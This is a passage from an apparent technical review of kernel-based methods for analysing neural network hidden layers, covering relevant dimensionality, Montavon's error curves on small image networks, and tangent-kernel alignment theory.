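The two curves can also cross, with the new one lower at small d and higher at large d. This means the layer has concentrated part of the label information in the leading components and lost another part, as feature extractors that discard detail typically do. Whether this is an improvement depends on how large a model one intends to build on the layer.

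Finally, the new curve can be higher throughout, because the layer has added noise or thrown away label information.

Montavon later described a fourth case, in which the curves cross the other way, with the new one higher at small d and lower at large d. This can happen when a sharp nonlinear function brings out structure that the previous layer's kernel could not represent. The task then needs more components, but a model that has them makes fewer errors.

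### Signal in the leading components, noise in all of them

The method depends on a result about kernels from 2008. Braun and colleagues split the label vector into two parts, y = g + ε. The entry of g for an input is the average label that such an input would have. With classes coded as +1 and −1, an input that belongs to the first class 90 percent of the time has g = 0.8. The remainder ε is noise. The projection of the labels on component i splits in the same way:

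u_iᵀy = u_iᵀg + u_iᵀε.

For the signal, they proved a bound of the form

|u_iᵀg| / √n ≤ C l_i + E,

where l_i is the i-th eigenvalue of K divided by n, C is a constant and E is a small error term. The eigenvalues of a smooth kernel fall quickly, so the signal must fade quickly too.

The noise, by contrast, spreads across all the components. The eigenvectors depend on the inputs and not on the labels, so they have no special relation to ε, and projecting ε on all of them rotates it. If the noise is independent between labels and has the same variance for each, it also has the same variance on every component. A plot of the absolute projections |u_iᵀy| then shows a few high values at the left, followed by a flat strip, the noise bed, that continues to the end. In an example with 100 points from the function sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx), Braun and colleagues projected the function values and the added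 noise separately. The function showed up only in the first few components, while the noise showed up in all of them.

The leading components can also be estimated from few inputs. The error in each eigenvalue is roughly proportional to the eigenvalue, plus a small constant, and the bound on the signal holds for finite samples. Late components are less reliable, because when eigenvalues approach the precision of computer arithmetic, the individual eigenvectors cannot be computed accurately. Braun and colleagues therefore looked for signal only in the first n/2 components.

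Two conditions limit how far this carries over to hidden layers. The first is that the kernel has to suit the task. The proof requires g to be some other function smoothed by the kernel. A continuous kernel can't produce a function that jumps, as labels do when they switch abruptly from one class to another.

The other condition is that the kernel must not depend on the noise in the labels, but a hidden-layer kernel depends on the training labels. If a network has memorised some mislabelled images, it may have moved them towards the wrong class, and the noise in their labels then appears in the leading components. The argument for a flat noise bed is therefore sound for inputs held out from training, as in the 2010 paper, but doubtful for the training inputs analysed in 2011.

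### Estimating the relevant dimensionality

The relevant dimensionality is the point where the signal sinks into the noise bed. Braun and colleagues gave two ways to find it. One treats the projections before a cut at d as draws from a normal distribution with variance σ₁² and those after the cut as draws from another with variance σ₂². The best cut minimises

(d/n) log σ₁² + ((n − d)/n) log σ₂²,

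where the two variances are the mean squared projections on either side. The other method predicts each label from the first d components fitted to all the other labels, and chooses the d with the smallest error.

They tested the estimates on 13 standard classification problems by fitting an unregularised linear model to the estimated number of components. If those components held all the relevant information, the model should do about as well as a support vector machine with the full kernel. It did on most problems, such as the banana-shaped classes, where the test errors were 11.3 and 11.5 percent. It did worse on a few, most clearly on ringnorm, where its error was 4.4 percent against the support vector machine's 1.7.

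The estimate is approximate. The figure of 34 for the banana problem came from a single sample, while over 100 samples the two methods gave median estimates of 24 and 26.

Knowing the dimensionality helps explain why a model predicts badly. Braun and colleagues constructed two regression problems with 100 points each, one using the rapidly oscillating function sin(35x) with little noise and the other using the sinc function with a lot of noise. The best models had almost the same test error, 43.7 and 44.4 percent of the label variance. The first estimation method estimated 50 dimensions and 16 percent noise for the oscillating function, and 9 dimensions and 41 percent noise for the sinc function. These estimates correctly suggest that more data would help only with the oscillating function, where the error fell to 2.4 percent with 1,000 points.

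However, the second method had estimated 25 dimensions and 41 percent noise for the same 100 oscillating points, and the estimated dimensionality rose to 142 with 1,000 points. Neither the dimensionality estimate nor the noise estimate is reliable when the sample is too small for the task.

A third example is closer to how the method is used on hidden layers, because it changes the representation but keeps the task the same. The task was to recognise splice sites, the boundaries of coding regions in DNA. The original data coded the four bases as the numbers 1 to 4, which made some pairs look more alike than others for no biological reason.

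| Representation of the DNA | Estimated dimensionality | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Bases as numbers 1 to 4, Gaussian kernel | 87 | 12.9% |
| Bases as separate binary indicators, Gaussian kernel | 11 | 7.6% |
| Kernel designed for DNA sequences | 29 | 5.5% |

Recoding the bases lowered both the error and the number of components needed. The specialised kernel then lowered the error further but needed more components, so a lower dimensionality does not always mean a better representation.

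### Noise and dimensionality as features of the curve

In the thesis, Montavon used this theory to read the dimensionality and the noise level from each layer's curve. The curve e(d) falls steeply while d runs through the components that carry signal. Each further component removes only its equal share of the noise, so the curve becomes a straight line with a gentle slope. The bend marks the dimensionality, and the slope after it gives the noise level.

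With a linear kernel, the four photographs show how a layer could change dimensionality and noise. A linear transformation can cut the dimensionality of the species task from two to one by enlarging the species unit until species varies more than brightness. The linear kernel cannot capture the labels (1, −1, −1, 1), so they look like pure noise however one rescales the units, and only a nonlinear layer can reduce that noise.

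"Noise" therefore includes whatever the kernel's leading components cannot represent, even if the labels contain nothing random. Montavon illustrated this with y = tanh(10x), a steep step with no noise. A wide Gaussian kernel gave a low dimensionality and a high noise bed, while a narrow one gave a higher dimensionality and a lower noise bed. A change in noise between two layers thus reflects how well each layer fits the kernel, and does not necessarily mean that label information has been gained or lost.

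This way of reading the curve works best for regression and for classes that overlap. When classes are cleanly separated, the target is flat within each class and jumps at the boundary. Reproducing the jump takes many fine-grained components, so the task looks high-dimensional at every layer and the curve has no clear bend. Montavon proposed restricting the analysis to inputs near the boundary, so that components are not used up fitting the flat parts. But on clean images of handwritten digits, Montavon could not easily identify a noise baseline even there. The other remedy is the logistic model of the 2011 paper, which only has to put the boundary in the right place and need not reproduce the flat parts.

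### The link to the alignment ratio

Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 paper computes the alignment ratio of Cristianini and colleagues, mentions kernel-target alignment by name or cites the 2001 paper. But the thesis version of the curve shows that the two methods use the same ingredients.

Take a single kernel with a fixed width and measure the squared error, summed over the inputs. Let Z_i² = ‖u_iᵀY‖² be the label energy on component i, the part of the target's squared length that lies along u_i. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and together span all n inputs, so the label energies add up to ‖Y‖². The best linear model on the first d components reproduces exactly the part of Y that lies along them. What remains is

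e(d) = Σ_{i>d} Z_i².

With no components, e(0) = ‖Y‖². Dividing by this gives

e(d) / e(0) = 1 − C(d), where C(d) = Σ_{i≤d} Z_i² / Σ_i Z_i².

The cumulative power C(d) is the share of the target's squared length that lies in the first d components. For squared error, an error curve is therefore a cumulative-power curve flipped vertically. This does not hold exactly for the classification curves of 2010 and 2011, which count misclassified inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) introduced C(d) in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* as a measure of how well a kernel suits a task. Canatar and Pehlevan later plotted it for hidden layers alongside centred alignment.

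The numerator of the alignment ratio adds up the same label energies, each weighted by its eigenvalue. Since Z_d² is the drop from e(d − 1) to e(d), one can write this sum in terms of the curve:

Σ_i λ_i Z_i² = Σ_d (λ_d − λ_{d+1}) (e(0) − e(d)),

with λ_{n+1} set to 0. The ratio thus adds up how far the curve has fallen at each d, and gives most weight to those d where the next eigenvalue is much smaller. Anyone who has the curve and the eigenvalues can compute the ratio, but the ratio does not determine the curve.

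For the four photographs with a linear kernel, the target has a squared length of 4, and all of it lies on the species component.

| Brightness signal a | Species signal b | e(0) | e(1) | e(2) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.970 |

In the first row brightness is the leading component, so the error does not fall until the second component enters.

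### What the curve keeps, and what it costs

A low alignment score can have two different causes, and the curve distinguishes them. In a large collection of photographs with equal numbers of the four kinds, the activations of the first row (a = 2, b = 1) have an alignment of 0.243 with species. They have the same alignment with a label that agrees with brightness in three quarters of the photographs of each species. A quarter of this label's energy lies on the brightness component and none on the species component.

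For species, the normalised error e(d)/e(0) falls from 1 with one component to 0 with two. For the other label, it is 0.75 with either one or two. Species is fully readable from the layer but not prominent. The other label is tied to the most prominent direction, but no classifier that uses only these activations can get more than 75 percent of the photographs right. In Montavon's terms, the species task has the higher dimensionality and the other task has the noise.

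With a linear kernel, the right-hand end of the curve is the squared error of a linear probe without an intercept, fitted and tested on the same inputs. The curve can therefore be used to test both of the weaker claims about a layer. Its final height shows whether a linear readout can recover the label, and how early it falls shows how prominent the label is.

The curve also has a simpler chance level than the alignment score. If the labels are unrelated to the layer, each component contains on average 1/n of the labels' energy for n inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the first ten components of a fixed kernel then reduce the squared error on those inputs by about 0.1 percent, whatever the layer's width.

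However, the curve depends only on the order of the eigenvalues, not their size. Dividing the species unit by ten in the first row of the table nearly eliminates the alignment but leaves the linear-kernel curve at 4, 4, 0. With a Gaussian kernel and many shades of brightness, the weakened species signal would eventually rank below finer and finer brightness components. The curve would then shift to the right, but only because the rank had changed.

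Because the curve depends on the order of the eigenvalues, it also jumps when a small change swaps two that are nearly equal. Changing a = 1.01 and b = 1 to a = 1 and b = 1.01 lowers the error at d = 1 from 4 to 0, while the alignment rises only from 0.700 to 0.714. If a and b are equal, the leading component is not unique, and e(1) can take any value from 0 to 4 depending on which eigenvector the software returns.

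The missing eigenvalues matter most for estimating how many labelled examples a new predictor would need. Canatar and colleagues showed that, for one kernel and noise-free labels, a target with higher cumulative power at every d has a lower normalised error at every training set size. They warned that this result does not extend to comparing different kernels on one target, which also requires the eigenvalues. Comparing a network's layers is a comparison of this kind. The curve alone comes close to an answer in one special case. If the eigenvalues drop sharply both just before and just after component d, then according to Canatar and Pehlevan a kernel predictor trained on about n/λ_d examples has a normalised error of roughly 1 − C(d). Few real layers will have eigenvalues that drop this sharply at every d.

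Kernel analysis also takes more computation than alignment. Once the Gram matrix for n inputs exists, computing the alignment takes on the order of n² operations, while a full eigendecomposition takes on the order of n³. Going from 2,500 inputs to 10,000 therefore multiplies the work of the eigendecomposition by 64. Trying nine candidate kernel widths on the raw input and on each layer of a four-layer network requires 45 decompositions. Montavon and colleagues chose 2,500 inputs in 2010 partly to keep this step fast.

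Curves are also harder to compare than single scores, especially when they cross. To plot error against depth, Montavon, Braun and Müller fixed the number of components, d, at 16 in the 2010 paper and 10 in the 2011 paper. This reduces each layer to one number again, and when two layers' curves cross, the choice of d determines which layer looks better.

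## Controlled experiments on small image networks, 2010 to 2013

Montavon and colleagues used the error curve to test two hypotheses about trained networks. The first was that each layer makes it easier for a simple model to perform the task accurately. The second was that the network's structure controls how fast this happens from layer to layer. In two papers and Montavon's thesis, they varied the architecture, training task and training settings of small image classifiers.

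The papers compared three types of network. The plain network, a multilayer perceptron, connects each unit to every unit in the previous layer and starts from random weights. The pretrained network has the same connections, but its starting weights come from a deep belief network, a model that learns the statistics of the images without labels. The convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image and then halves the resolution by pooling neighbouring outputs.

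Most of the experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits.

| | 2010 paper | 2011 paper | 2013 thesis, plain networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST | MNIST, greyscale CIFAR photographs | MNIST, with and without a second digit superposed |
| Training images | 45,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Images analysed | 10,000 unseen | the same 10,000 | 1,000 unseen |
| Hidden layers of the plain network | three of 784 units | two of 1,600 (MNIST) or 3,600 (CIFAR) | 100, 50 and 25 units |
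| Components for comparing layers | 16 | 10 | whole curve |

The 16 and 10 components are close to the number of classes, which is ten in both data sets. If a layer collapsed each class to a single point, its Gram matrix would have at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, and ten components would be enough to predict every label. The error at d = 10 or 16 therefore roughly measures how far a layer is from having one compact cluster per class.

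### Unseen digits and an untrained baseline

In 2010, Montavon and colleagues analysed each architecture without supervised training, after training on digit recognition, and after training on an alternative task. The alternative task was to tell an original digit from one that had undergone any of 11 combinations of rotation and flipping. The transformations determined the labels, so 45,000 images gave 540,000 examples without manual labelling. They hoped the network would learn features that also help to recognise digits.

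With random weights, every layer of the plain network made digit recognition harder, while the first layers of a convolutional network made it slightly easier. A random fully connected layer treats neighbouring and distant pixels alike, whereas convolution and pooling build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. Some of a convolutional network's good score is therefore due to its architecture. A falling error across layers is evidence of learning in the plain network, where the error rises without training, but is not in itself evidence of learning in the first layers of a convolutional network.

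The pretrained network also improved the representation before training on any labels. This is a weaker baseline because the network had already learned from images, and the result shows only that learning without labels can produce structure relevant to the digits.

After training on the alternative task, the first layers of the convolutional and pretrained networks transferred well to digit recognition. The plain network did worse after this training than it did with random weights. One component of its first-layer weights dominated the others, which Montavon and colleagues blamed for the poor transfer. Its first-layer filters also looked different depending on which of the two tasks it was trained on, so the plain network seemed to specialise from the start.

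Training on digits lowered the error from layer to layer in all three architectures, and later layers needed fewer components for the same accuracy. In the plain network, the error at 16 components began to fall in the first layers (early discrimination), but in the other two, most of the fall came in the last layers (late discrimination). Montavon and colleagues cautioned that these results do not prove that deep networks are statistically superior. A kernel model with enough components might do as well on the raw pixels as on the last layer.

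### Photographs, and a fixed training error

The 2011 paper added 10,000 greyscale photographs from CIFAR, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Montavon and colleagues stopped training each network when it misclassified 2.5 percent of its training images. This made the networks fit their data equally well, so a difference between two curves would not simply mean that one network had learned more. To check the architectures, they also trained them in the usual way on the full data sets and measured the error on new images.

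| Network | Where the error falls, MNIST | Test error, full MNIST | Where the error falls, CIFAR | Test error, full CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | from the first layer | 1.6% | at the last layer | 48.1% |
| Pretrained | mostly the last layers | 1.3% | over several layers | 46.8% |
| Convolutional | mostly the last layers | 0.9% | over several layers | 32.4% |

The MNIST results repeat those of 2010. On CIFAR the pattern is reversed, and the plain network discriminates late. The alternative task in this paper was to detect whether an image had been flipped vertically. On both data sets, training on this task improved the first layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks for the original task but did not improve the plain network.

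Montavon and colleagues then varied the training settings of the plain network on MNIST. Discrimination shifted towards the first layers when they raised the learning rate, used fewer units per layer, strengthened the penalty on large weights or trained for longer. The penalty applied only to the last layer's weights, so it may have caused this shift simply by restricting that layer.

These shifts complicate the second hypothesis. If one architecture can discriminate early or late depending on its learning rate, comparing three architectures at one setting does not isolate the effect of structure. The same learning rate may also disturb a plain network more than a convolutional one. The experiments show that structure matters at the settings used, but not that it has a larger effect than the settings.

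### What the reuse of training images does to the results

A more serious problem with the 2011 analysis is that it reused the images the network was trained on, and cross-validating the simple model does not fix this.

Suppose the 10,000 photographs had random labels. A large enough network could still memorise the labels down to an error of 2.5 percent, and its outputs would then sort the photographs by those labels. A model fitted to the outputs for half the photographs would predict the labels of the other half almost perfectly, because the network had memorised those too. Cross-validation would therefore not reveal that no model could do better than chance on new photographs, which is an error of 90 percent.

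The plain network on CIFAR was not far from this case. It got 48.1 percent of new photographs wrong even after training on the full data set, but its error on the 10,000 photographs used in the analysis was 2.5 percent by design. Much of the fall at its last layer must therefore come from memorised photographs. Its late discrimination describes how it fitted its training set, and the curve for unseen photographs could look quite different.

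Measuring alignment on the training data probably inflates the scores of the late layers most. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) examined plain networks that learned to fit training data with some wrong labels. The average activations of correctly and wrongly labelled examples moved apart during training, most of all in the layers nearest the output. Those layers had come to reflect the label assigned to each example, even when it was wrong.

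On MNIST the problem is much smaller. After full training, all three architectures misclassified fewer than 2 percent of new digits, which leaves little room for a gap between training digits and new ones, even with 10,000 training images. The 2010 paper found the same contrast between the architectures on unseen digits. The finding that the plain network discriminates early and the other two discriminate late therefore still holds for MNIST. Among the training settings, the effect of longer training is the most doubtful, because longer training also fits the network more closely to the analysed images.

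Neither experiment gives much evidence of how far its results depend on chance. The error bars in the 2010 paper run from the simple model's training error to its test error, so they do not show how much the result would vary between networks with different starting weights. Sampling of images adds little uncertainty there, since an error rate of 10 percent on 7,500 test images has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. Variation between training runs could be much larger. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) addresses part of this problem by developing exact tests of whether a change in class separation between two layers is more than chance.

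### The path to the last layer

Even with unseen images, part of the first hypothesis is true by construction. The last layer in both papers is the network's output, which gives one probability per class. If the network classifies well, these outputs sort the inputs by class, and about ten components are enough to predict the class. A low error at the last layer therefore adds nothing to the test accuracy. The errors at the earlier layers are informative because nothing forces the error to fall at every layer.

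Dimensionality can rise at individual steps within a network. Montavon analysed the convolution and pooling steps of one network separately. The convolution lowered the noise but raised the number of components the task needed, and pooling then reduced it. The 2010 and 2011 papers counted the two steps as one layer, so their results do not show the rise.

That network had learned from a harder version of MNIST, in which each image also contains an unrelated digit at lower contrast. Montavon used the same data to test whether plain networks remove both noise and dimensions, analyzing the 1,000 test images closest to a point near a class boundary. On ordinary MNIST, the number of components needed for a given error fell from layer to layer. On the noisy version, the error curve for the raw pixels became almost straight after about 100 components, with a slope that reflects the noise. In a network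 with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, this slope decreased from layer to layer. In a network with rectifier units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, most of the denoising happened in the first layer.

This is better evidence than the CIFAR curves because the images were new and the intermediate layers could have behaved differently. But it covers only one neighbourhood of the input space, and another class boundary might give different curves.

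A further experiment in the thesis avoids the problem of a last layer that is trained to separate the classes. A deep Boltzmann machine learns the probability distribution of its inputs through several layers of binary units. Its training uses no labels, so nothing in the objective requires the top layer to sort digits by class. Montavon trained such machines on digits, handwritten letters and spectrograms of spoken words, and analysed random samples of 1,000 test examples, repeating each analysis five times. The top layers needed fewer components to predict the labels than the input did. Montavon attributed this to the data forming separate clusters that largely coincide with the classes, so that a model of the data has to represent the gaps between them.

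The top layers were less useful for new classes. In machines that used feedback from higher layers to compute their activations, the top layer represented the training classes well but poorly represented flipped digits, or digits when the training data contained only letters. The intermediate layers transferred better.

### Learning noise and early discrimination

Why should a plain network do most of its work in the first layers? Montavon first argued that gradient descent has a tendency to share the work out. In a linear network with one unit per layer, the output is w_L ⋯ w_1 x, and the gradient for one weight is

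∂E/∂w_l = (∂E/∂x_L) · (w_1 w_2 ⋯ w_L) · x / w_l,

where E is the error and x_L the output. The weight itself stands in the denominator, so the smallest weight receives the largest update. Take two layers with weights 1 and 0.1 and a target product of 1. With very small steps, the squares of both weights grow by the same amount, and training ends at about 1.27 and 0.79. The ratio between them has dropped from 10 to 1.6.

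The thesis distinguishes three sources of noise in the learning process that can upset this balance. Networks usually learn from a few examples at a time, so each update follows only an estimate of the true gradient. A large step can overshoot when the error surface curves sharply. Regularisation can also add noise, for example when a training method deliberately perturbs the network.

Montavon tested each source on the plain MNIST network. One version learned from single examples instead of batches of 25. Another had a constant of 3 added to its activations, which makes the error surface badly shaped for gradient descent. A third had random noise added to its output gradients. In all three, the first layer did most of the discrimination, and the later layers changed little.

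The thesis offers two explanations. The first is saturation, which occurs on the flat part of a sigmoid, where changing the weight hardly changes the output. In a toy network y = v·tanh(wx), the best solution was w = v = 1, but the error rises steeply if w falls slightly below 1. At w = 2.7 and v = 0.97, the error is a little higher and almost flat. Random updates keep pushing the weights away from the steep optimum, and once the weights reach the flat region, the gradient is too small to bring them back quickly. The unit then gives nearly the same output for every input, so the layer has few dimensions and loses detail that later layers cannot restore.

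The second explanation treats the network as a noisy communication channel. If every layer corrupts what passes through it, the safest solution is to extract the class early and have the remaining layers pass it on. Using more layers for the computation reduces the error from too simple a function but increases the error from accumulated noise, so the best compromise computes with fewer layers when training is noisier.

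Later experiments support the link between noise and early discrimination. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) measured class separation by comparing the spread within classes with the spread between them. They trained networks on MNIST and varied the noise from labels, inputs, learning rate, batch size and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On average over ten runs, more noise from each source shifted the separation towards the first layers. In a single run at each of three learning rates, separation changed across the layers in a similar way for test and training images, so the 2011 result for the learning rate is unlikely to be an artefact of reusing the training set.

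Saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues found the same shift in linear networks, which have no saturating units. Their own explanation is closer to the noisy channel. Noise accumulates as activations pass forward, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest gradients and learn least. When there is little noise, the nonlinear functions weaken the gradients that reach the first layers, so the deep layers learn most.

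Montavon also expected convolutional networks not to show this effect, reasoning that layers limited to small filters cannot compute the class early. Shi and colleagues produced early separation in a deep convolutional network by adding 30 percent dropout. Their network restored the image to its original size after each pooling step, so it is not quite the kind Montavon had in mind, but convolution alone evidently does not prevent early separation.

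Later work gives less support to the 2011 finding about capacity, that wider plain networks discriminate between classes in later layers. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, mostly found the reverse in larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a 19-layer network, a linear probe reached 95 percent of the network's final accuracy at layer 8 with a quarter of the normal width, and at layer 7 with normal or double width. The two results may be compatible, since a linear probe can use directions of low variance that the first ten kernel components leave out. A wide network could make the classes linearly readable in early layers but represent them in the leading kernel components only in later layers.

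In 2010, Montavon and colleagues concluded that the best representations arise when a network discriminates only in its last layers, and suggested that this might explain why pretrained and convolutional networks generalise better. Their CIFAR results fit this badly, because the plain network discriminated latest and had the highest test error. Shi and colleagues found the best accuracy when the layers shared the separation evenly. In their single runs on MNIST, test accuracy was 91.9 percent with late separation, 92.5 percent with even separation and 90.0 percent with early separation. In the convolutional network, 5 percent dropout made late separation more even and improved accuracy, while 30 percent made separation early and reduced accuracy. Some learning noise therefore seems to help, and late discrimination is not in itself a sign of a good network.

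## Theory: why training raises alignment and when alignment predicts error

Training often separated the classes in the hidden layers of the small image networks of 2010 to 2013, and theorists have since derived this effect for simplified networks. Most of their results concern the tangent kernel, which is computed from a network's gradients, rather than the hidden-layer kernel, which is computed from its activations. The two kernels are related, but their alignment scores for the same network can be quite different.

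### The tangent kernel and the hidden-layer kernel

For a network with one output f(x) and weights θ_1, θ_2 and so on, the tangent kernel is

k(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p).

The tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on the input x changes the output for x′. In extremely wide networks with the usual scaling of the weights, this kernel and the hidden-layer kernels hardly change during training, which researchers call lazy training. In networks of ordinary width the tangent kernel does change, and the theory of alignment describes how.

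Each layer's weights contribute their own term to the sum. If h(x) is the activation vector of the last hidden layer and the output is f(x) = w·h(x), the derivative of f with respect to w is h(x). The output weights therefore contribute h(x)·h(x′), which is the linear kernel of the last hidden layer, and the earlier weights add the rest. For a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, f(x) = w·Wx, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, wrote out the whole kernel:

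k(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + ‖w‖² x·x′.

In the four-photograph example, the tangent kernel has a higher alignment than its hidden-layer term. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, brightness and species, each either +1 or −1. The first layer doubles the brightness and leaves the species unchanged, which gives the activations used before, and the output weights w = (0, 1) select the species. The hidden-layer Gram matrix is 4ssᵀ + yyᵀ, with an alignment of 0.243. The first-layer weights add ssᵀ + yyᵀ, so the tangent kernel is 5ssᵀ + 2yyᵀ, with an alignment of 0.371.

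Hidden layers further down affect the tangent kernel less directly. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Lou, Mingard and colleagues, 2022) showed that the weights leading into a layer contribute a product of two kernels to the tangent kernel. One is the linear kernel of the layer below, and the other compares the gradients of the output with respect to the layer itself. Either factor can change the tangent kernel's alignment, so a change in alignment does not always mean that a hidden layer's representation has changed.

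### How gradient descent produces alignment

*A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (Shan and Bordelon, 2021) gives the clearest derivation, for the tangent kernel of deep linear networks. The network has L hidden layers, a single output and no nonlinear functions. Its weights start very small, and it learns by gradient descent with tiny steps. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, y = β·x, where β has length 1.

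1. Gradient descent changes neighbouring weight matrices in step with each other, so that the difference W_ℓW_ℓᵀ − W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} stays constant throughout training.
2. Because the initial weights are small, this difference starts near zero and remains there. Hence W_ℓW_ℓᵀ ≈ W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1}.
3. The output weights form a single vector w, and wwᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The matrix before it must therefore also have a single direction, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier matrix in turn.
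4. The first layer then passes on only one number for each input, r·x for some unit vector r, and the later layers merely rescale it. To fit the labels, r has to turn until it equals β.
5. The first-layer weights contribute a multiple of x·x′ to the tangent kernel. Each of the L later sets of weights contributes the same multiple of (r·x)(r·x′), which on the training data has become yyᵀ.

The final Gram matrix is therefore proportional to

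L yyᵀ + K₀,

where K₀ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. So alignment does not require nonlinear functions, it never becomes perfect, and it should be stronger in deeper networks. If the inputs have D dimensions and vary equally in all of them, the formula gives an alignment of (L + 1)/√((L + 1)² + D − 1). With 100 dimensions, that is 0.10 for the raw inputs, 0.20 with one hidden layer, 0.52 with five and 0.74 with ten. Shan and Bordelon checked the prediction about depth on rectifier networks that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. The networks started with similar alignment, and the deeper ones ended with more.

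The same argument implies that after training, every hidden layer's Gram matrix is a multiple of yyᵀ and has an alignment of exactly 1, because each layer carries only the number r·x. The tangent kernel's alignment increases with depth because the kernel sums more of these terms. The linear theory explains why training raises the alignment of hidden layers, but not why alignment should rise gradually from one layer to the next, as Montavon and colleagues often found. The gradual rise must come from nonlinear functions, larger initial weights or incomplete training.

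Shan and Bordelon also analysed a rectifier network with one hidden layer, tracking the hidden-layer term separately. Early in training on n examples, this term grows about n/2 times faster along the label vector than along an average direction. The term from the first-layer weights grows equally in all directions, so all of the alignment comes from the hidden layer. The derivation assumes that the network is wide enough that no unit switches on or off for any input, but simulations agreed with it. The hidden layer aligned with the training labels even though they were random and had no pattern to discover.

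When a network has several outputs, they all share the last hidden layer, so that layer's kernel aligns with every class to a similar extent. The other term, which comes from the earlier weights, can specialise by class. In a network that learned to separate ten clusters, each output's part of this term aligned with its own class about twice as fast as with the others.

In *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, Takakura and Suzuki (2024) later proved bounds on the alignment of the hidden-layer kernel on new inputs, for targets that depend on a d-dimensional input through only one direction. Before training, the alignment is at most of order 1/√d, which vanishes as d grows. In the best network for about d log d training examples, the alignment stays above a constant that does not depend on d. The proof assumes that the output weights adapt instantly to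 the current hidden layer. The loss then depends on the hidden layer only through its Gram matrix, and a low loss guarantees a high alignment.

This theorem describes the network at the end of training, which may take very long to reach. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained by noisy gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. The guaranteed training time grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker, and the theorem requires a weaker penalty for larger d. In a simulation with 15 input dimensions and 2,000 hidden units, Takakura and Suzuki did see the alignment rise during training.

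### Alignment before the loss falls

Alignment can be almost complete before a network's predictions have noticeably improved. Atanasov and colleagues (2021) called this silent alignment and derived it for the tangent kernel of linear networks with small initial weights and whitened inputs, meaning inputs transformed so that they vary equally in all directions. In two-layer networks, only the kernel's hidden-layer term becomes more aligned with the target, because the other term is always a multiple of x·x′.

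Alignment precedes the fall in loss because the output is a product of weights. When w and W are both tiny, their product is even smaller, so the error is nearly equal to the labels. The gradient then makes W grow only in the direction β, and this growth soon exceeds the random starting values. Alignment takes a time of order 1/s, where s is the strength of the relation between inputs and labels. The loss starts to fall only at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. With s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 postpones the fall from about 4.6 to 13.8 but does not delay the alignment. Once aligned, the kernel grows in size without changing direction.

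In networks with more layers, smaller initial weights delay both the leveling off of the alignment and the start of the fall in loss by similar factors, so the theory no longer guarantees a gap between them. In simulations, the alignment still leveled off first. It also did so in a two-layer rectifier network that learned to distinguish 1,000 whitened images of zeros and ones, where the loss took about six times as long to start falling as the alignment took to level off.

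The effect is weaker when the inputs have not been whitened, because the first layer then turns towards Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the correlation matrix of the inputs. If the target depends equally on two uncorrelated features and one has four times the variance of the other, the layer first weights them 4 to 1 and has to correct this later, while the loss is already falling. On photographs, Atanasov and colleagues found that the further the data were from being white, the longer the alignment kept changing.

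Natural images are far from white, so silent alignment might have had little practical relevance. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) found it under more realistic conditions in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. They divided each network's output by a constant γ. The hidden layers hardly need to change to match the labels when γ is small, but must change more as γ grows. The networks trained on fresh images at every step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small batches. The researchers measured alignment using the last hidden layer's kernel on held-out images, so memorisation could not raise the score.

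At large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The alignment of the last hidden layer rose during the flat period. This happened in plain networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In a convolutional network, the rise was slight, and the alignment fell again after the loss dropped. When time was rescaled to account for γ, networks with different large values of γ followed similar alignment curves, with slightly higher alignment for larger γ.

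### Dependence on the matrix norm

Whether the alignment rises during the flat period depends on which norm is used to measure the size of the Gram matrix. The usual score divides by the Frobenius norm, √(Σλ_i²). In the 2024 study, Atanasov and colleagues also tried the operator norm, which is the largest eigenvalue, and the nuclear norm, which for a Gram matrix is the sum of the eigenvalues. They reported that the nuclear norm worked best. With the other two, the alignment sometimes dipped before the loss fell, when they had expected it to rise.

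An invented example shows how this can happen. A layer starts with 100 components, each with an eigenvalue of 1, and the labels lie along one of them. The label component's eigenvalue then doubles to 2, an unrelated component's grows to 49, and the other 98 each shrink to 0.5.

| Norm in the denominator | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Frobenius | 0.100 | 0.041 |
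| Operator | 1.000 | 0.041 |

The eigenvalues sum to 100 both times. With the nuclear norm, the score is the share of the layer's total variation that lies along the labels, and this share has doubled. For the four photographs, the score is 20 percent, the share of variance that species explains. The other two norms are strongly affected by the one large component unrelated to the task.

There are good reasons to prefer the nuclear norm for measuring how prominent the labels are. Preferring it because it shows the expected rise is a weaker argument, and a curve that rises under one norm and falls under another is poor evidence of when a layer began to learn. Small eigenvalues can also affect alignment computed with the nuclear norm. Atanasov and colleagues attributed the late fall in the convolutional network to the growth of these eigenvalues, which increased the denominator faster than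 the numerator.

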